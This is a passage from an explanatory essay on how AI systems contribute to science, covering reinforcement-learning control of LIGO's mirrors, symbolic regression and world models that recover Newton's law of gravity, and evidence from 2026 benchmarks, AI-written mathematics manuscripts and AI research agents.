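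The controller also creates noise. If *G* is the strength of its correction at a given frequency, the remaining tilt in a simple linear system is

$$\text{tilt}=\frac{1}{1+G}\times\text{disturbance}\;-\;\frac{G}{1+G}\times\text{sensor error}$$

A large *G* suppresses the disturbance but passes on almost all of the sensor error, and a small *G* does the opposite. The fraction of the disturbance that remains and the fraction of the sensor error that gets through always add up to 1, so no linear controller can make both small at the same frequency. LIGO needs a large *G* below 3 hertz, where the ground moves a lot and the sensors work well. It needs a small *G* between 10 and 30 hertz, where the sensor error is far larger than the true tilt and would make the controller shake the mirrors. But if *G* falls too quickly in between, the system can become unstable.

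*Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Google DeepMind and LIGO researchers, *Science*, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to this problem. The team worked on one control loop, which governs a particular up-and-down tilt of the mirrors in both arms. They describe it as the hardest of LIGO's alignment loops to stabilize and optimize.

The researchers first built a simulation from measurements of the Livingston detector. In each training episode, they varied the strength of the ground vibration and how the instability behaved, so the network would learn to control more than one version of the detector. The network received no examples of good control, only a reward for its actions in the simulation.

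To calculate the reward, the program splits the mirror's behaviour into frequency bands with three filters. One checks that the mirror stays aligned at low frequencies, another that the controller does little between 8 and 30 hertz, and the last that it doesn't create new noise above 40 hertz. Each check gives a score between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies them:

$$r=s_{\text{alignment}}\times s_{8\text{–}30\text{ Hz}}\times s_{>40\text{ Hz}}$$

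Multiplying the scores prevents the network from making up for a failure in one band with good results in others. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their product is only 0.08.

After training the network, the team tested it on further simulated disturbances, froze its weights, and connected it to the real detector in place of the existing controller for that loop. It ran for more than ten minutes in a test on 5 December 2024, and for well over an hour in total, including tests in April and August. At low frequencies, it kept the mirrors about as steady as the usual controller did. Between 10 and 30 hertz, it reduced the control noise by a factor of more than 30, and by up to 100 in parts of that band.

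These figures refer to the noise that one control loop adds, so LIGO as a whole did not become 30 times more sensitive. The detector has hundreds of motions to stabilize, and other sources of noise remain. But the loop's noise fell below the limit set by quantum effects, so it would no longer hold back improvements elsewhere. If engineers can do the same for the other loops, LIGO should be able to observe heavier black holes and give earlier warning of neutron-star mergers.

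Unlike Urania, the network depended on a working detector, because its simulation was based on measurements of one. But it needed no recordings of gravitational waves, and Livingston's engineers could have made the same measurements before September 2015.

It is less clear how much of the improvement required deep learning. The team also used a conventional mathematical method to design linear controllers, which did about as well as the network in simulation. But these controllers reacted very aggressively to disturbances and were themselves unstable, so the team didn't consider them safe to run on the observatory. The network's main advantage was achieving similarly low noise with a controller that LIGO's operators could use.

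## Learning the laws that predict what to look for

LIGO's templates came from general relativity, which had predicted a wave that nobody had seen. Could a learning system have supplied such a theory?

"Finding a theory" can mean three things, and Mercury provides an example of each. Astronomers have known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit slowly turns by more than Newton's law of gravity can explain. The excess is about 43 arcseconds per century, roughly the apparent width of a small coin seen from 100 metres.

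- **Predicting the data.** Anyone who only wants to know where Mercury will be can add 43 arcseconds per century to the tables.
- **Finding a compact formula.** In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This small change gives Mercury's extra turning and applies to every planet.
- **Proposing new concepts.** Einstein's theory of 1915 replaced the force of gravity with curved space and time. It gives the 43 arcseconds without any number adjusted to fit them, and it also implies gravitational waves.

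Hall's formula fits Mercury well, but nothing in it suggests that gravity travels in waves. LIGO needed a theory of Einstein's kind.

### Finding a formula in a table

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of a formula and a program finds the constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. Suppose someone has measured a force *F* at four distances *r*:

| Distance *r* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
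|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force *F* | 12.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The true law is *F* = 12/*r*², and the measurements contain small errors. The program may use *r*, constants, and the four signs +, −, × and ÷. A typical search goes like this:

1. Write some short formulas at random, such as *c*, *r* + *c* and *c*/*r*.
2. For each formula, find the constants that make the mean squared error as small as possible.
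3. Keep the best formula of each length and make random changes to it. For example, replacing *r* with *r* × *r* turns *c*/*r* into *c*/(*r* × *r*).
4. Repeat many times, then compare the best formulas, taking their length into account.

The last step is necessary because a longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better. A common solution is to calculate how much the error falls for each symbol added:

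$$\text{score}=\frac{\ln(\text{error of the shorter formula})-\ln(\text{error of this formula})}{\text{number of extra symbols}}$$

| Formula | Symbols | Best constants | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 1 | 4.3 | 21.0 | – |
| *c*/*r* | 3 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| *c*/(*r* × *r*) | 5 | 12.1 | 0.0053 | 3.3 |
| *c*/(*r* × *r*) + *b* | 7 | 12.1 and −0.04 | 0.0044 | 0.1 |

The last formula has the smallest error only because its extra constant fits the measurement errors. The inverse-square law has by far the highest score.

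Longer formulas are much harder to find. Six symbols can form 7,776 strings of length five, but about 3.7 million billion of length twenty. Programs therefore make further assumptions. Some only fit the coefficients of a fixed list of terms, as *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) explains in a study of the orbit of Mars. Another program, AI Feynman, uses a neural network to test whether the unknown formula has symmetries or splits into separate parts, then solves the parts one at a time. The general idea dates back to at least 1977, when Pat Langley described BACON, a program that looked for laws in data.

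In the example, the table already had columns for distance and force. Someone had to invent the concept of force and decide that distance was what mattered, and the search didn't help with either.

### Newton's law from the planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals over 33 years. The data did not include forces. They calculated the accelerations from the velocities, and used the first 30 years for training and the rest for testing.

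They first trained a neural network to predict the accelerations. The network contains a function that takes two bodies and the displacement between them, and outputs an interaction **e**. It also has one adjustable number *v* for each body. It then calculates the acceleration of body *i* as

$$\mathbf a_i=\frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf e_{ij},\qquad \mathbf e_{ij}=-\mathbf e_{ji}$$

The left-hand equation is Newton's second law, with *v* as the mass and **e** as the force. The right-hand one is his third law, that every force comes with an equal and opposite force. Training can change the function and the values of *v*, but not this structure.

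The team then used a symbolic regression program called PySR to find a formula for the trained function. From over 100 million candidates, the best was Newton's law of gravity,

$$\mathbf F=-\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf r$$

Here **r** is the displacement, so the force falls as 1/*r*². The network's estimates of the masses were off by about 9% on average. When the team replaced the network's function with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted after a few months.

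The remaining errors in the masses make physical sense. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it can only be worked out from the body's pull on others. Mercury and Venus have no moons and barely affect the other bodies in the data, so the estimates of their masses were poor.

This method finds a formula once people have supplied the right concepts. The team built in the two laws of motion, along with the assumptions that forces from different bodies add up and that only relative positions matter. They also rotated the data at random during training so that no direction was special. Lemos and colleagues say the rediscovery was only possible with such assumptions. Newton had to formulate the laws of motion as well as the law of gravity. The team's data were also cleaner than his. They came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions by fitting known laws of gravity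 to observations, so the data were produced using the law the method was meant to find.

Built-in assumptions can also exclude the right answer. Lemos and colleagues' network adds up forces between pairs, so it cannot represent a force that exists only when three bodies are present. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) uses a more general network, which learns one energy-related function that determines all the motion. After training on 20,000 simulated trajectories, it recovered a three-body force with an error of about 2%. Every learner needs some assumptions, and *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that the question is which to choose. It warns against imposing symmetries too strictly, because an imperfect detector can break a symmetry in the data even if the symmetry holds in nature.

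### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network would find the law by itself if it learned to predict orbits very well. The team simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote the positions as sequences. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position, as a language model learns to predict the next word. To make positions more like words, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol.

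The network very accurately predicted orbits that were not in its training data. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a method that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

The team then wanted to know what the network assumes when data are scarce, which researchers call its inductive bias. According to Newton, a planet's future depends only on the current state, meaning the masses, relative positions and velocities. If two recorded orbits end in the same state, anything one can calculate from that state must be the same for both. The test works as follows:

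1. Create 100 small datasets of 100 orbits each. In each one, the value to predict is a different simple function of the state.
2. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Ask all the copies to make predictions for the same new orbits.
4. For each pair of orbits *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, measure how similarly the copies treat them:

$$I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb E_D\left[\big(m_D(x_i)-m_D(x_j)\big)^2\right]$$

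Here *m*_D is the copy trained on dataset *D*, and the average is over all the datasets. A value near zero means the copies almost always give the two orbits the same answer. The team compared these values with those from a simple model that received the true state. A network that relied on Newton's state would produce a pattern similar to the simple model's, but this network often treated very different states alike and similar states differently.

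A further test looked for the force law directly. The team trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then ran symbolic regression on its predictions. They did this five times and got five different formulas, including

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\frac1{m_1}\right)$$

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This may read too much into the formulas. They drew the five samples, which they call galaxies, at random from the same test set. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and the first one above hardly varies, staying between 0.54 and 1 whatever the mass is. A safer conclusion is that the network's predictions followed no compact law.

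The data contained enough information to find a law. A simple method that averages the forces from the two most similar known states led to Newton's law all five times. However, the team gave this method the masses, positions and velocities, whereas the network had to work them out from a list of coordinates.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. The move their transformer ranked highest was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model tended to fail to distinguish different boards that allow the same legal moves. It was trained only to predict moves, and partial information about the board was often enough for that. The training still helped on a new task, judging which colour had more pieces. The transformer reached about 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same kind of network without the earlier training.

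The team also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet around its sun, along with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Newton's law has only one unknown constant here, so anyone who recognised the situation could have solved it from a single known value. The law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, but most of their answers were poor, and symbolic regression didn't recover the law from any of them. The experiment covered only five solar systems and the models are more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models. It does show that a model trained on a law can still fail to use it where it applies.

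### What helps a network learn the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. At the start of training, nothing in the network encodes that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even in Vafa and colleagues' trained network, a bin's internal numbers gave only a rough estimate of its true position, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. A network that can't represent distances properly is unlikely to learn a law that depends on them.

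Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up in long forecasts and sent planets into the sun or off to infinity. To prevent this, the researchers added noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to correct for errors. It then predicted orbits better than a network with bins, but mainly by fitting an ellipse to the last 100 positions and continuing the curve, which matches Kepler's description of orbits and doesn't use Newton's force.

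The force appeared when they let the network see only the last two positions. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws say that

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-\frac{GM}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\mathbf r_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the third bends its path towards the sun. Two points aren't enough to fit an ellipse directly, so the network has to calculate something like the force to get the bend right. Liu and colleagues checked this by estimating the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. The fit, measured by R² (where 1 is perfect), was about 0.999 with two positions and 0.9 with 100. For the dimensions of the ellipse, it was about 0.9 with two positions and 0.998 with 100.

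A general-purpose network can learn something equivalent to Newton's force, with much less built in than Lemos and colleagues needed. But the researchers chose a window of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. Two positions are also enough to determine the third only because *GM* is the same in all their simulated systems. They would not be enough if the sun's mass varied, as it does in Vafa and colleagues' data. The longer window also gave more accurate forecasts, so anyone judging the networks by accuracy alone would have chosen the one that used ellipses.

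In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that retraining a network to test its knowledge can destroy that knowledge. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the retrained network stopped using quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. They recommend leaving the network unchanged and reading the physics from it with a weighted sum. This method recovered the inverse-square pattern in systems outside the training range with a correlation above 0.9, versus about 0.05 for tests that retrain the network.

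A weighted sum can show that a network contains information about the force, but the network may never use it. Vafa and colleagues' test shows whether the network uses Newton's state when it learns something new. That is closer to what we want from a theory, since Newton's law was valuable partly because it also explained tides and comets. But if retraining does damage the network, their test could miss knowledge that a gentler method of adapting it would preserve. With both methods, researchers have to know about force before they can look for it.

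Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested whether physical knowledge improves long forecasts. They trained a network that forecasts orbits to also estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved its forecasts, even though the network doesn't use the estimate to make them. In a separate test on images of a swinging pendulum, a program learned equations of motion and used them to calculate each future state. The typical error in the angle over 20 seconds fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. But more accurate estimates of physical quantities didn't always lead to better long forecasts, so it matters whether the program uses the physics to produce its predictions. As in Lemos and colleagues' work, people supplied part of the mechanics.

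### Deutsch's argument about explanation

David Deutsch, a physicist at the University of Oxford, thinks that people who hope to get theories from data misunderstand what theories are. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that theories are "bold conjectures", in the words of the introduction to *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), and that evidence can test them but not produce them.

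Mercury's orbit shows why this is plausible. The observations fitted both Hall's formula and Einstein's theory, so they couldn't by themselves have led to one rather than the other. They were also only a list of positions, with nothing about curved space, so Einstein had to guess that gravity was curvature and then work out whether the guess agreed with them.

Deutsch concludes from this, in his essay *Creative blocks*, that the ability that sets human brains apart can't be specified in the way that other features of a program can. A programmer can say what counts as winning at chess, but not what a good explanation will contain before anyone has thought of it. Deutsch expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think as broadly as a person, but he doesn't think current work is leading there. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, a summary of a discussion with him from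 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, includes the claim that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI."

One reply is that a program can guess too. In a discussion of *Creative blocks* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that creativity must involve some kind of search, which experience with similar problems can make more efficient. Symbolic regression already works by guessing formulas and testing them. In the earlier example, the program reached *c*/(*r* × *r*) by a random change and used the table only to check whether the formula was good.

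Deutsch could answer that such a program guesses only in terms that people have given it. No formula built from two masses and a distance can express the idea that space is curved. This seriously limits Lemos and colleagues' search, but it limits a language model much less, because a language model can use any concept in its training text and define new ones.

It is harder to say how a program should choose between its conjectures. Deutsch's standard is that a good explanation is hard to vary. If Mercury's orbit had turned a little faster, Hall could have changed his exponent slightly, but Einstein had no such number to adjust. A program could partly measure this by counting the digits that a theory must take from the data. Hall's exponent needs eight decimal places, and Einstein's explanation of Mercury needs none. But a new theory often has few successes at first, and a system that keeps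 only what immediately improves its score might discard it.

Deutsch is right that data alone don't determine a theory, but it doesn't follow that a learning system can't conjecture one. Experiments could test whether any system can make a conjecture as good as Einstein's, for instance by using a model trained only on text from before 1915.

### AI in theoretical physics in 2026

In 2026, AI systems contributed to several new results in theoretical physics. One concerns gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision from a number called a scattering amplitude. Textbooks usually give this number as zero, in the simplest approximation, when one gluon spins the opposite way to all the others. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed that it isn't always zero. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*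 (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for any number of gluons and that another model proved it. The researchers then checked the formula by hand with an established method. The result corrects a common belief about an existing theory without changing the theory.

*How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* also describes an experiment in which AI agents had to find such a formula from numerical values of an amplitude at different input frequencies. Physicists had already published the formula, which takes different forms in different regions of the input. Of 18 runs with a single agent, 15 found a correct formula for at least one region, but only four combined the pieces into a complete formula and tested it in new regions. The researchers then set up two teams that separated proposing formulas from checking them, and both found the complete formula without hints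 or access to the published answer. The researchers also report new amplitudes for water waves, another extension of known physics.

A program can calculate the value of such an amplitude for any input, so the agents can test every guess quickly. But they still have to work out what to guess, and no finite number of tests proves that a formula always holds.

In *Gluons and Knots* (2026), an automated research system devised the structure of one formula. The formula was wrong, and the human author corrected several details. After the first version of the paper, GPT-6 Astra found another way to reach the main result. The paper is perhaps the closest of these cases to a new concept, because it connects two subjects that physicists and mathematicians usually study separately. But both subjects already existed, and the human author worked out what the formula meant.

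Other results also stay within established theory. Some studies have used numerical simulations to check AI-assisted formulas for gravitational waves, but these formulas assume the waves exist. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) cites a calculation by Matthew Schwartz that uses effective field theory, a standard method in particle physics.

Much of the theoretical work behind LIGO involved working out what to look for, from Einstein's 1916 prediction of gravitational waves to the waveforms of merging black holes. AI systems can now help with such work, but their results so far haven't replaced an existing theory with a new one, as general relativity did. A new framework would also be much harder to check. A program can test a proposed gluon formula against known values almost at once, but physicists first observed gravitational waves directly a century after Einstein predicted them.

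## Benchmark scores and open-ended research

The AI systems that found new gluon formulas in 2026 started with a question from physicists and a quick way to test each guess. Most measurements of AI progress share these features because they come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. LIGO's physicists had no fixed task and no score, so a high benchmark result is limited evidence that an AI system could do their kind of work.

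### What a benchmark fixes in advance

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of problems at the level of professional research. The table compares it with the search for gravitational waves.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | LIGO |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Someone who knows the answer has written it out in full | Theorists argued until the 1960s about whether the waves were real |
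| Form of the answer | A number or other object that a program can check | Weber listened for ringing bars, while others decided to compare light paths |
| Scoring | A program accepts or rejects the answer | The collaboration had to work out how often noise would imitate a signal |
| Time | The tester sets a limit | The detection came 43 years after Weiss's noise analysis, and nobody could have predicted that |

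Knowing that a problem has an answer helps a great deal. Someone who makes no progress on a Tier 4 problem can be fairly sure that the fault is theirs. When the first large interferometers detected nothing between 2002 and 2011, physicists had to judge whether the detectors were not sensitive enough or the sources were too rare.

Parts of LIGO's work resemble benchmarks once someone has defined them. Urania had an objective function to minimize, and the network that steadied LIGO's mirrors had a reward. But physicists had spent decades finding out which quantities were worth improving.

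### How fast scores have risen

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best system scored about 5% on its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model then solved the only remaining problem that no AI system had solved. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. Those errors may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise.

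METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests which ones an AI system can complete. If a task takes a person time *t*, METR's estimate of the system's chance of success has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is *h*, because the chance is one half when *t* = *h*. If β were 1, the system would have an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long.

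GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

I don't think extending the trend to LIGO means much. Forty-three years of full-time work is about 86,000 hours, or 16 hours doubled a little over 12 times. At the doubling time of about four months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026, AI would reach tasks of that length in roughly four years. But METR's tasks come with instructions and a way of scoring the result, whereas much of the work in those 43 years went into finding out what the task was.

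### Solving problems that nobody had solved

Tier 4 problems have known answers. Solving an open problem is closer to discovery, but how often systems do this is hard to judge from announcements. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures. They also often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians helped.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set up a test for Epoch AI that avoids most of these problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects questions posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. From 652 that were still open, he picked those he considered the most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 conjectures. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The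 test works like this:

1. People write the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A program helped to translate some of the conjectures, and Bloom reviewed those translations.
2. The AI system gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.
3. It has to prove either the conjecture or its opposite in Lean.
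4. A separate program checks that the proof is valid, that it proves exactly the original statement, and that it doesn't assume the result.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. At $300 an attempt, Astra's 68 attempts work out to roughly $10,000 per solution. Astra also disproved another conjecture in the same run, but this didn't count because it cost $405.

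That conjecture is easy to explain. Suppose we want a set of whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that such improvements are limited. For a set of *n* numbers, the largest should always satisfy

$$N\ge c\,2^{n}$$

for some fixed positive number *c*. Astra proved that no such *c* exists.

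Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with bigger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, failed. The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and then reach its budget limit while translating it into Lean.

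By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in a large release from OpenAI.

### How OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have fared

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and came from an internal evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI had expanded these evaluations because its models were getting nearly everything right on its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

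*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. If these claims are all correct, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted. The true figure may be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

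OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The Infobae article, from late November, mentions no further withdrawals. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

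About 42% of the main results come with a complete Lean proof. One of them concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The famous and still unproven Riemann hypothesis is that all these zeros have a real part of 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). Proving the full hypothesis would reduce this bound to about *x*^(1/2).

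People must still check that the formal statement in a Lean proof means the same as the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so for these results. The check should be easy for the zeta result, because its statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. OpenAI did not produce the zeta result by its usual procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

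Results without a Lean proof are harder to trust, especially when they build on each other. One manuscript claims that no program can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page argument relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A mistake in either could invalidate it, just as the sign error invalidated the two dependent manuscripts.

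Checking the manuscripts takes time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and just one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Quality also varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read cited other people's work better.

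Even if many of these results fail, the Lean proofs and the smaller Erdős test show that a learning system can solve problems for which it had no solution to copy. The models had presumably trained on many proofs of other theorems, but mathematicians also learn by studying existing proofs.

### Agents with an open research question

Most research is less tidy than mathematics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and deciding what to do next. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

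One question was how to control the personas a language model can adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model have changed in character. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, time on graphics processors, and full access to the web.

The agents did all of the engineering themselves. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results in two papers. Nine of the researchers' eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the researchers rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

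The agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to what the original authors had first tried, but the agents tested them poorly. They ran quick experiments on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and dropped an idea as soon as one experiment failed. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

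LIGO's physicists also had to interpret years of observing without a detection. They had estimates of how strong gravitational waves should be and how much noise the detectors had, so they didn't conclude that the waves were undetectable. An agent that tests an idea on a small dataset needs the same kind of estimate before it can learn anything from a negative result.

A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons that the human reviewers gave later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

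Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This agent did use real data of the right kind and spent its whole budget in just over two days. Otherwise the result was much the same.

Several limitations make it hard to generalise far from this study. It covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. A software fault erased one agent's working memory 14 times. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and that they couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model. GPT-6 Astra, which has come out since, succeeded in the Erdős test, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing.

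OpenAI's account of its agents is more favourable, but it describes a different kind of work. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities. This is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' findings, since the hardest part of their projects was deciding what to do when the original plan stopped working.

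### Does it come down to a cheap verifier?

Mathematics and programming have something most sciences lack, which is a cheap and reliable verifier. Suppose each attempt at a problem costs *c*, checking it costs *v*, and the chance of success is *p*. The average cost of a success is

$$\frac{c+v}{p}$$

In the Erdős test, *c* was $300, *p* was about 3% and checking cost almost nothing, so the expected cost per success was about $10,000. If checking each attempt took $1,000 of a specialist's time, that would rise to about $43,000. If each attempt required a new detector, hardly anyone could afford a failed attempt.

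An unreliable verifier causes a further problem. At a 3% success rate, 100 attempts produce three right answers. A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in ten will also let through about ten mistakes, so most accepted answers will be wrong. False alarms cause the same problem in LIGO's searches.

Peer review is a noisy check of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

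The best evidence for this explanation comes from AI research. Agents have beaten human experts at tasks where a program scores the result, such as making a small language model train more efficiently. But agents failed when Kirgis and colleagues gave them a question from the same field without a score. A verifier that uses little compute also makes training easier, since reinforcement learning needs a reward.

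First Proof is a series of tests that give AI systems unpublished research problems without automatic checking of the solutions. In the first round, the systems together solved perhaps eight of ten problems, but they also produced thousands of pages of what the mathematician Daniel Litt called garbage in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In the second round, thirty expert referees judged 39 submissions, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.

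But the referees passed at least one solution for seven of the ten problems in that round, and none of those solutions was in Lean. Over half of the main results in OpenAI's October release also have no Lean proof, but Sutherland still expects most of them to be right or fixable. So models can often produce correct proofs that no program has checked. They may have learned to do this from training on problems with checkable answers.

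A verifier isn't enough by itself, either. All 172 failed attempts on the Erdős conjectures had access to a perfect verifier. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had an imperfect critic and made poor use of it. The critic rejected every draft, so we can't tell whether it would have accepted a good one.

People also have to write the verifiers, and these can be unreliable. Another Epoch AI benchmark uses only open problems whose solutions a program can check directly, but Epoch AI removed two of them in July 2026 because their verifiers didn't reliably identify correct solutions. Checking a result also doesn't show whether it is new or important. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found solutions in existing papers.

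### Choosing the question

People chose nearly all the problems described so far. Bloom picked the Erdős conjectures, and the researchers in Kirgis and colleagues' study wrote the questions for their agents. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it started its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carried a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model then took about 88 hours to produce its disputed solution to the one about the equations of fluid motion.

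Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote Litt, who finds it harder to discover the right intermediate statements than to prove them. In The Washington Post (2026), historian of computing Rodrigo Ochigame suggests that mathematicians may come to spend more time setting research directions and judging which ideas matter.

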